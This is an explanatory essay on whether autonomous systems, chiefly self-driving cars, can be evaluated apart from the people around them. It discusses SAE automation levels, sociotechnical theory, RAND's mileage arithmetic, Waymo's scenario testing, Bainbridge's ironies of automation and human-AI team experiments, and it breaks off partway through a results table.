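# Human-AI integration: whether autonomous systems can be evaluated apart from the people around them

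## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Developers usually test an autonomous system as a machine, counting its errors, measuring its reliability and reporting a score. Suppose a driverless car passes every test its developer set, including hundreds at junctions with stop signs. In its first week of service, it comes to a junction where a police officer is telling drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore the stop sign, a situation that no test covered. The car stops at the sign and blocks the junction until a remote worker sends it a path around the officer.

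This case is invented, but the officer with the loudspeaker comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. SAE does not count such an officer as a driver of the car, only as someone who creates conditions for the car to sense. One reaction to the blocked junction is that the developer needed one more test scenario. Critics from human factors (the study of how people and machines work together), safety engineering and the social sciences think instead that the developer tested the wrong thing, since the officer, the other drivers and the worker in the office all had a part in what happened. The same dispute comes up for any system that works among people, but self-driving cars supply most of the evidence, because they run on public streets and their crashes leave records.

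### Three strengths of the claim

The critics claim that nobody can properly evaluate an autonomous system apart from the people around it. The claim can mean at least three things, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

The weak claim is that a test result holds only for a stated context. The car's passes in stop-sign tests are good evidence about similar junctions but poor evidence about junctions where a policeman is shouting. Hardly anyone would deny this claim, and it also applies to a tyre tested only on dry tarmac. The machine is still what is being tested, and the remedy is to test it in more conditions and report accurately which ones.

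The middle claim is that performance belongs jointly to the machine and the people around it. How long the junction stayed blocked depended on the car's software, how quickly the worker answered and how good the suggested path was. The claim is substantive only if it means that the machine and the people affect each other, not just that people were involved. For example, if a supervisor's attention drifts when the machine rarely errs, separate tests of the machine and the supervisor would not show how well the two perform together. Where the parts do not interact in this way, separate tests would be enough. The middle claim is therefore empirical, and it could be true of one arrangement of people and machines and false of another.

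The strong claim is that an evaluation must also cover social effects and who decides. This raises questions such as who sat in the queue behind the car, whether the city had any say in whether the cars came, and who decided how many blocked junctions a week are acceptable. Even a perfect measurement of the car and the office worker together would not answer these questions. Crash data alone cannot settle the strong claim either way, because that claim is partly about what an evaluation is for.

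Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the next. A regulator could test the car and its remote staff as a unit, as the middle claim recommends, and leave the question of who benefits to elected politicians. Someone else could accept crash tests of the machine alone and still want a separate inquiry into how robotaxis affect bus services. When a well-tested car fails in a situation its tests left out, that failure alone supports only the weak claim.

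### Evaluation and autonomy

Evaluating a system means gathering evidence about how well it does something and judging whether that is good enough for some use. The evaluator has to choose what to judge, the conditions to judge it in, a measure, and the decision the judgement will inform. The weak claim is about the conditions, the middle claim is about what is judged, and the strong claim is about the measure and the decision.

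The meaning of "autonomy" is less settled. In robotics and artificial intelligence research it long meant the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but casual usage stretched it until "autonomous" meant much the same as "automated". SAE International avoids the word for this reason. It also objects that "autonomous vehicle" obscures whether the vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with anyone outside it, and prefers to call a system with such a dependence "cooperative". It adds that in law autonomy means self-governance, which no driving system has. The word matters to this dispute because a person who calls the car at the junction autonomous already half-assumes that the office worker is not part of it. In the loose, common sense, an autonomous system is one that acts without a person approving each action, however much help it gets.

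### Who does what in an automated car

SAE's scheme sorts driving features into six levels by how a person and a system divide the real-time work of driving. That work covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing a destination or a time to travel.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system fails |
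|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within stated limits | System | A person who must be ready to take over |
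| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within stated limits | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a typically skilled person could | System | System |

Level 2 is partial automation, in which the system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task are called an automated driving system. Level 3 still relies on a person, who may stop watching the road but must respond when the system signals for help. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. SAE International compares noticing this signal to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without having watched the alarm.

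The levels describe individual features, so one car can offer a Level 1 feature and a Level 3 feature and change level during a trip. They also describe the manufacturer's intentions. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify it. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat with a Level 3 system engaged still counts as the person ready to take over, because the design assigns them that role. A level also doesn't measure how well a system performs, and SAE rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. An evaluator can therefore learn from the level who is supposed to be watching the road, but not whether they are watching it.

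It also means little without the operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have driven themselves at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 must give both its level and its domain. This is more or less the weak claim, written into the industry's own standard. The standard gives little guidance about people, however. Its definition of the domain is open-ended and covers traffic, but its examples concern roads, weather, daylight, speed and lane markings, and none specifies how people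 in the street will behave.

A safety driver is someone a developer employs to sit in a test vehicle and take over when the system errs. Under SAE's rules, a system designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during such testing, even though the safety driver is supervising it the whole time. That makes sense for a label that records design intent, but an evaluator has to be more careful, because a crash-free month with a safety driver aboard reflects the performance of both the software and the driver.

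A remote assistant is a person in an office who answers a driverless car's questions or suggests a path, without steering it. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE separates this from remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time, and does not count remote driving as driving automation. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), someone who worked on the 2021 edition of the levels ranks these two terms among its more important changes.

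Under SAE's definitions, the worker in the opening case advised the car but did none of the driving. This distinction is reasonable because a Level 4 system must be able to bring itself to a stable stop without help, so the assistant's job is to get the trip moving again. Someone who holds the middle claim would reply that a car stopped in a junction is performing poorly, and that both the car and the worker were needed to get it moving again.

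### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The idea that people and machines perform jointly is much older than self-driving cars. It goes back to a 1951 article by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth on the "longwall" method of mining in British coal mines. Trist was a social scientist and a founder of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Bamforth was a miner who had become a fellow there. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, the article examined how a change of technology broke up the social structure of the miners' work.

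Trist described the background thirty years later in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). The newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not keeping pace. Men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Before mechanisation, small groups had been responsible for the whole cycle of work and had run it themselves. Longwall working replaced them with large bodies of men who each did a single task, while supervisors took over coordination and their methods became coercive. On this account, productivity lagged because the machines came with a way of organising work that destroyed the small groups.

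Trist was persuaded by what Bamforth found when he went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. The men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, were working in largely self-governing groups, a system they had proposed with union support. The groups swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Their work was also more mechanised than the old groups' had been. Trist reported low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity, in sharp contrast to the conventional parts of the same pit.

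This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Better roof control had made it possible to work the Haighmoor seam with a shorter face, so the seam differed from the rest of the pit in its engineering as well as its teams, and we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from each. Trist was also looking back on an idea he had spent much of his career on. But the Haighmoor men did show that the machinery had not determined how the work was organised. The Tavistock researchers went on to study pits in North West Durham at differing levels of mechanisation. In *Socio-technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace their practice of treating each production unit as a socio-technical system to the 1951 study.

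Their conclusion is close to the middle claim. Trist took the whole work system as the basic unit, rather than the single job, and held that economic performance depended on how well the people and the equipment fitted each other. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, call the resulting principle joint optimisation, meaning that improving the social or the technical part in isolation makes the whole do worse. Trist also thought such studies had to run at three levels: the work group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and society at large. Much of the present disagreement is about how many of these levels an evaluation should cover.

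Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, define a system as a set of interrelated elements that function together towards a shared goal. The three basic building blocks of a sociotechnical system are technologies, human agents and institutions, where "institutions" means the formal or customary rules that enable and constrain how people deal with each other. Sociotechnical systems that include AI also have artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without having intentions, and technical rules, which regulate how those agents interact with each other and with other technologies. At the blocked junction, the car and its sensors are technology, the officer and the remote assistant are human agents, and traffic law and the company's policy on when a car should call for help are institutions. The driving software comes closest to being an artificial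 agent, at least insofar as it adapts.

Kudina and van de Poel illustrate the point with an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, and some conflict, so choosing among them requires knowing who is vulnerable in this setting. Even with a well-chosen metric, a fair outcome also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent. If that is right, testing the algorithm alone cannot establish that it is fair, which is the kind of support the strong claim needs.

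The example works well for fairness but applies less clearly to crashes, since people can mostly agree on whether a car hit a cyclist without first agreeing about institutions. They may still disagree about how many such collisions are tolerable and who should bear the risk.

### Four views of what to evaluate

The weak claim is compatible with all four competing views on how to evaluate a driverless car. The view that people and machines should be tested together depends on the middle claim. The view that safety belongs to the whole system of control extends that claim to companies and regulators. Only the view that evaluation should include social consequences needs the strong claim.

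- The self-driving system as a driver: evaluate the automated driving system's own driving, against the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.
- The human and the machine together: evaluate the joint human-machine system, which is the machine and the people who work with it, measured as one unit.
- Safety as a matter of control: evaluate the control structure, the chain of controllers from software to regulator, with the commands they send and the feedback they receive.
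- Social consequences included: evaluate the effects on all parties, from conception to regulation, which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo call social-systems analysis.

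## The view that a self-driving system can be judged as a driver

Developers can argue that an automated driving system should be tested by itself, much as a learner driver is. A driving examiner judges the learner without assessing nearby cyclists or asking whether the town needs another driver, and few people think this makes the test worse. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task and nobody has to stand ready to take over, so its hardware and software can be examined as the driver.

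Engineers can also test driving software in a way that nobody can test a learner driver. They can put two versions through the same near miss, and if the newer one does worse, they know that something they changed is the cause and can fix it. They can do this in simulation, before the car encounters anyone. Testing the car together with the people around it loses some of these advantages, because a crowd never behaves the same way twice, a bad result for a car and its supervisor doesn't show which of the two needs to improve, and real people have to be present.

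Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has published a good deal about how it runs such an examination. Because the company is evaluating its own system, its results deserve more caution than its descriptions of method.

### Why developers do not just count miles

The obvious way to test a driver is to let it drive and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that would take, using the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

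Suppose a test fleet has exactly the human death rate, r, and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, a developer needs a death-free run so long that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

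n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told the trade site GlobalSpec. Automotive Fleet quotes her as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. By the formula, ordinary human drivers have roughly a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone, so that distance is too short to support conclusions about deaths.

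The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no one dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only one time in twenty. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety would generally require hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, and called for new test methods and for regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

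Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, proposed counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from killing people, and that driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would require 1 million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each for a year. The same fleet would need 275 years to drive the distance required for deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND work, lists human drivers' rates for several outcomes, and the formula converts each rate into a required distance.

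| Outcome counted | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none at all |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |
| All crashes, with an estimate for unreported ones | 382 | 0.8 million |

Counting crashes instead of deaths shortens the distance a fleet must drive, but the developer has to assume that a fleet with few crashes will also have few deaths. That could be false of a machine that makes rare but terrible mistakes. A spotless record is also harder to achieve when milder outcomes count. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* lists twenty contacts in the company's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Two met the criteria for a national crash database, while another involved a plastic sign that blew into a car.

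The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but developers keep changing theirs. Strictly, the count of miles restarts with every software release. A company deciding whether to ship next month's version cannot wait for 275 million miles, or even 4 million. This probably pushed developers towards simulation as much as the size of the RAND figure did.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by June 2026, with injury crashes well below its human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release, so these miles, which came after release, do not refute them. Waymo uses its crash record as a check in hindsight and judges readiness by other means.

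### Testing the car in scenarios

One of those means is a library of staged emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which the car has to respond to another road user's surprising behavior, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked vehicle. Engineers begin with a structured list of who could be involved, where each party starts and ends up, and what signs or signals control the junction. They remove combinations that fall outside the operating domain or could not produce a conflict. They then compare the list with national crash databases and with footage of ordinary drivers' crashes and near misses. These sources also supply realistic speeds and accelerations for the tests.

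Before opening driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo looked for ways that driving there would differ from the scenarios it had used in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Its data showed that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so engineers added cases in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. They also added scooter riders who swerve out of a crosswalk and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

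For most scenarios, staff act out a safe version on a closed track while the car's sensors record it. Engineers then shift the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation until the car has to take urgent action. If even the safe version would be too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate the sensor data artificially. The candidate software then drives every scenario in simulation, which takes weeks rather than years.

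The simulation might make the car look safer than it is. To check, Waymo restages about 70 scenarios on the track with soft mannequins and lets the car hit them if its software fails to avoid them. The simulation has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. This check is sensible, but it works only for targets that a car can safely hit, so it cannot validate the simulated crashes between vehicles. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times on the same software, and the collision score usually shifted by no more than 1.5%.

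This repeatability helps engineers work out why a score has changed. One new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians. Because the scenarios had stayed the same, engineers could trace the increase to the new version braking early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. They judged the new behaviour more cautious, and the release still met the pass mark, so they made no further changes, though their judgement can be disputed.

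The library is less complete than its size suggests. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing. In each case a safety driver had taken over, and engineers then simulated what the car might have done otherwise. A quarter of the collisions matched nothing in the library. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways nobody had listed. Waymo added the missing cases, which is the right remedy and all the weak claim requires. Still, a quarter is a lot for a library that engineers had already checked against national crash data.

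### The attentive driver as a yardstick

Some collisions are unavoidable for any driver, so a simulated collision is not always a failure. Waymo therefore runs each scenario a second time, replacing its software with a model of a human driver called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) describes NIEON as a consistently attentive driver that does not exist in the human population.

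The hard part is deciding when such a driver should react. In a laboratory, timing can start when a light comes on, but traffic has no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the approach behind the model, which starts timing when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. For example, a car rolling towards the end of a side street will probably stop. If it keeps rolling, evidence builds up that it won't, and the modelled driver responds once there is enough. The response time increases linearly with the time this build-up takes, and researchers fitted this relationship to real drivers who were looking at the road.

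Lowering the threshold produces a reference driver that reacts faster, much like choosing a faster percentile of the population. Waymo uses a faster reference driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The modelled driver tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts whichever turns out best, although a real driver can't try all three and choose afterward.

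To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in each of 35 groups of scenarios, on both collisions and serious-injury events. Because severe harm is rare, an injury model estimates the probability of serious injury in each simulated impact. The impact counts as a serious-injury event if that probability reaches 5% for crashes between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians and cyclists, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed.

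The modelled driver sets a high standard for reacting to danger. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues rebuilt real fatal crashes from one operating domain and put Waymo's software into them. Waymo later put the modelled driver into such crashes, where it had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, ReD ("reference driver"), developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences and trying to avoid surprise.

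But the comparison is weaker at measuring how well a driver avoids dangerous situations, which is much of good driving. In the case of the crossing pedestrians, the software's earlier braking also changed when the modelled driver began its evasive manoeuvre, so the model was responding to a situation that the software had helped create. A car that often got into dangerous situations could score well for getting out of them, so other tests have to measure how often they arise.

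European regulators also use the human driver as their baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds this baseline in a United Nations regulation and an EU one, though only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the system's own operating domain.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Conventional car safety work deals largely with parts that break. An automated car can hit someone even when every part works as designed, and engineers call the effort to prevent this "safety of the intended functionality". *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) defines the problems this work addresses as those caused by insufficiencies in the intended function or its implementation.

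A blind spot is a simple example. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, attribute blind spots to the choice and placement of sensors. The car cannot detect a child in a blind spot even when nothing has failed. Engineers trace a chain from the condition that triggers the hazard, through the car's behaviour and the presence of somebody it could hurt, to the harm. They can break the chain in several places, for instance by adding a sensor or making the car slow down wherever something blocks its view.

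This works for hazards that somebody has thought of. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) says that a developer must also justify confidence about risk in unknown scenarios, which no one can test directly. Waymo relies partly on a proxy, the rate at which its engineers discover new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate suggests that fewer such scenarios remain to be found, unless the engineers have kept looking in the same places.

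### The safety case and the decision to release

Developers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Waymo's safety case must support the conclusion that a release poses no unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release.

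One criterion compares the system with the modelled driver. Another compares predicted collisions per million miles with human rates, and others cover traffic rules, cyberattack and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. There are also target rates for improper stops, strandings and delays to other vehicles, so a car that blocks a junction because it cannot interpret a police officer's signals counts against a release even if it doesn't hit anyone. Several criteria assess the company's procedures, including whether staff have completed their hazard analyses.

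The specialist in charge of each method reports to a committee of senior leaders. The committee drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No criterion formally outranks the others. The board weighs them by judgement because, the company says, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. The board's approval also sets how quickly the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided between cities.

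Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets for these criteria, although Waymo has described some elsewhere, such as the pass mark for the collision scenarios. They argue, reasonably, that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. But an outsider can learn from their list only what kinds of evidence the board considers, not how much of it is enough. Waymo (2025) concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that the most basic difficulty was deciding when the evidence suffices, and its participants reported no generally effective solution. The lack of an agreed threshold weakens any developer's claim to have proved its car safe, but it does little to support the rival views, since a test of people and machines together would also need a pass mark.

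The scope of the safety case is harder to reconcile with the examiner's view. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues apply the safety case to the whole driverless ride-hailing service, including dispatchers, roadside crews and remote assistants, and call automated driving at scale a "socio-technical system". So the best-documented developer already evaluates more than a driver. This leaves only the narrower claim that engineers can usefully test the driving part of the service by itself.

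### Simulated people and real ones

These tests include other people but limit what they can do. A recorded pedestrian walks the same path whatever the new software does, unless engineers add a model that lets her react. The scripted drivers in Waymo's library repeat the kinds of mistakes found in crash records and road footage. Kusano and colleagues openly assume that people will go on starting similar conflicts as driverless cars mix with traffic. They also mention work on simulated agents that learn realistic behaviour, though agents trained on past traffic still learn how people behaved then.

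The scenarios also leave out collisions in which a third party runs into the car after it brakes or swerves, because estimating them would mean predicting what other people do. The basic collision count likewise omits impacts to the rear of the car and any impact while it is stationary because, according to Waymo, the modelled driver would fare the same in such cases. That may be true within a scenario, but a car that stops where no human would gives the drivers behind it more chances to hit it. More than half the contacts in Waymo's first million rider-only miles involved a human driver hitting a stationary Waymo car. The release criteria do address this elsewhere, by estimating how much improper stops contribute to collisions.

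Developers have a good reason to hold other people's behaviour fixed. If the software and the modelled driver face the same pedestrian doing the same thing, any difference in the outcome comes from the driving. This inference fails if people treat driverless cars differently from human drivers. A motorist who learns that driverless cars always give way might start cutting in front of them. A simulated motorist who copies how people treat each other never learns this. Pedestrians might learn it too, and only evidence from real streets can show whether they do.

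The developers reply that testing continues after release. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), monitoring on the road shows whether the car meets the measures used to approve it. The company releases each version to the fleet in stages and can suspend some or all of the service. It also adds new kinds of conflict to its scenario library, so if motorists do start cutting in, the next version of the software will be tested against simulated motorists who do the same. A driving licence works in a similar way, since a person who has passed the test can still lose the licence for a bad driving record.

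This answer works well where adaptation is common and shows up quickly. It is weaker for rare and severe harm, because the RAND arithmetic applies again there. Favarò and colleagues themselves expected high confidence in measured outcomes to take a number of years. The answer also loses part of the separate test's appeal, because developers learn about adaptation only after the public is exposed to the car, and the figures they then collect describe the car among people who have already adjusted to it.

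## The view that the human and the machine must be tested together

The case for testing driving software by itself is strongest when nobody has to stand by while it drives. Many automated systems have a person standing by, including partially automated cars, test cars with safety drivers, airliners and chemical plants. Human-factors researchers argue that in such systems the machine affects how much practice the person gets and how closely she watches. Separate tests of the person and the machine, even if accurate, may therefore fail to predict how the two will perform together.

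### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about computer-controlled industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people might expect.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection not chosen to suit people's strengths. The job is usually to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

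Taking over from a computer requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, while under inexperienced ones it swung back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer control the plant may have become an inexperienced operator again. A plant that needs manual control also probably has something wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary operation required, despite having had less practice.

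The operator also has to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information. The operator's general knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

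Monitoring is harder than it looks. Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks, and people do not closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

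Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's work. The plant's owners installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the owners thought human judgement inadequate for these decisions, it is odd to rely on it to check them.

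Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. But engineers cannot simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training for surprises can only teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

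Some of these findings apply to cars better than others. The half-hour limit may not apply directly, because more happens on a road than on a control panel, but a safety driver is watching for the software's mistakes, which are much rarer than events in traffic. A Level 3 car alerts the driver when she needs to take over, so she doesn't have to monitor it, but she still has to work out what is happening on the road within seconds. Loss of skill is also still a concern, and Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* raises it about the people who will supervise robotaxis in London. It argues that a supervisor also needs the confidence to challenge the machine and the authority to intervene.

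### A better machine with a worse supervisor

A simple calculation shows why this matters for testing. If a machine makes e errors per mile and its supervisor catches a share c of them in time, the pair fails at a rate of:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose a machine makes one error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Together they fail once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes only one error every 100,000 miles. The supervisor now sees so few errors that she gets bored and catches only 20% of them. The pair now fails once every 125,000 miles, so making the machine ten times more reliable has increased the distance between failures by only 25%.

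These numbers are invented, but they show how separate tests could mislead. A developer who had measured the supervisor with the old machine would combine her 90% with the new machine's error rate and predict one failure in a million miles, when the actual failure rate would be eight times that.

| Machine errs once in | Supervisor catches | Pair fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 90% | 100,000 miles |
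| 50,000 miles | 20% | 62,500 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 20% | 125,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 90% (the developer's assumption) | 1,000,000 miles |

If the machine became only five times better and the supervisor's catch rate still fell to 20%, the pair would fail more often than before. With these catch rates, any improvement of less than eightfold makes the pair worse. Once the machine is more than ten times better, however, it fails less often than the original pair even if the supervisor catches nothing. So the worry applies mainly to machines that are good enough to make a supervisor inattentive but not yet good enough to work without one.

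The real relationship between error rate and attention has to be measured, and the drop from 90% to 20% might be too steep. But *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) describes the same pattern for test cars. Koopman and Osyk hold that a supervisor's ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so that keeping the car safe gets harder as the software matures. They propose that developers base the safety argument for road testing on how well supervisors cope with the failures they are likely to meet. The best-known failure of such supervision is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

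The same boredom makes the pair hard to test. A safety driver who covers 100 miles a day would see an error about every 100 working days with the old machine and about every 1,000, or roughly four years of work, with the new one. A week-long trial with fresh volunteers would measure people who are still paying attention. The developer could stage extra errors to get results sooner, but frequent errors give people a reason to watch, which changes the attention the trial is meant to measure. Bainbridge similarly advised against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

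The remaining option is to observe the pair over a long period. By the RAND formula, showing with 95% confidence that the pair fails no more than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles without a failure. A fleet could drive that far, but its supervisors would have to be as bored as they would be in ordinary service, and the developer might have to start again after a software release that changed how often they had to intervene. Advocates of separate tests can fairly point out that their method takes only weeks, but it is faster because it doesn't measure the supervisor's attention.

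### Treating the pair as one unit

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who helped found cognitive systems engineering, call the joint human-machine system a "joint cognitive system". They advise studying what the operator and the machine achieve together, such as keeping a plant under control, instead of studying the operator's mind and the machine separately and then the interface between them.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have made a similar case. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs skills for working with others, contrary to the common assumption that a smarter machine needs less help. They want developers to choose which capabilities to build with this need in mind, so that teamwork is part of the machine's competence from the start. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019) replied in a letter that welcomed the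 article but objected that its own writers and many others had been making this case for three decades, supported by theories, computational models and experiments.

A series of American workshops in 2019 and 2020 applied the idea to assurance, the work of establishing that a system can be trusted. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report on the workshops, says that the best team of human and machine should be able to outperform the best human or the best machine. This is a goal rather than a finding, and a demanding one, because a team can do much better than the person did alone and still fall short of it.

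The report is more useful on what to test. Topcu and colleagues ask when a software update should require recertifying the system, its operators or the two together. In the supervisor example, the update that made errors rarer also made the old measurement of the supervisor obsolete, so a regulator who recertified only the software would miss most of what had changed. They also warn that coordination between a system and its operator can introduce failures. But they admit that the field lacked testbeds and methods for measuring how well such teams perform in realistically complex settings, which they thought was one reason assurance lagged behind the technology.

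Five years later, at least one research programme still had this gap. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects supported by a British programme on the safety of autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method for understanding the work system around the technology. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to learn how staff, tasks, tools and the organisation affected one another.

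At least one of the other 21 projects did consider people. It predicted how drivers busy with something else would take over from an automated car, and involved users in its evaluation. Preston and colleagues do not count it as fully human-centred because it left out the wider setting. They are developing a framework to meet this broader standard, so they have some interest in finding that existing projects fall short. Even so, their review suggests that developers more readily study the person at the controls than the workplace around that person.

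### Experiments with people, AI and both together

An experimenter needs to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together to find out whether they work well as a pair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments on a range of tasks, from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

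Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 comparisons, they found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

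Both results can hold in the same hospital. Managers who compare doctors with and without an AI tool may find a real improvement but never learn that the tool would have done better alone. The second baseline is harsh, though, because choosing whichever of the human or the AI scored higher after the results are in partly reflects luck. That may account for a little of the shortfall.

One set of experiments shows how much the person matters. The researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks that included spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

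| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
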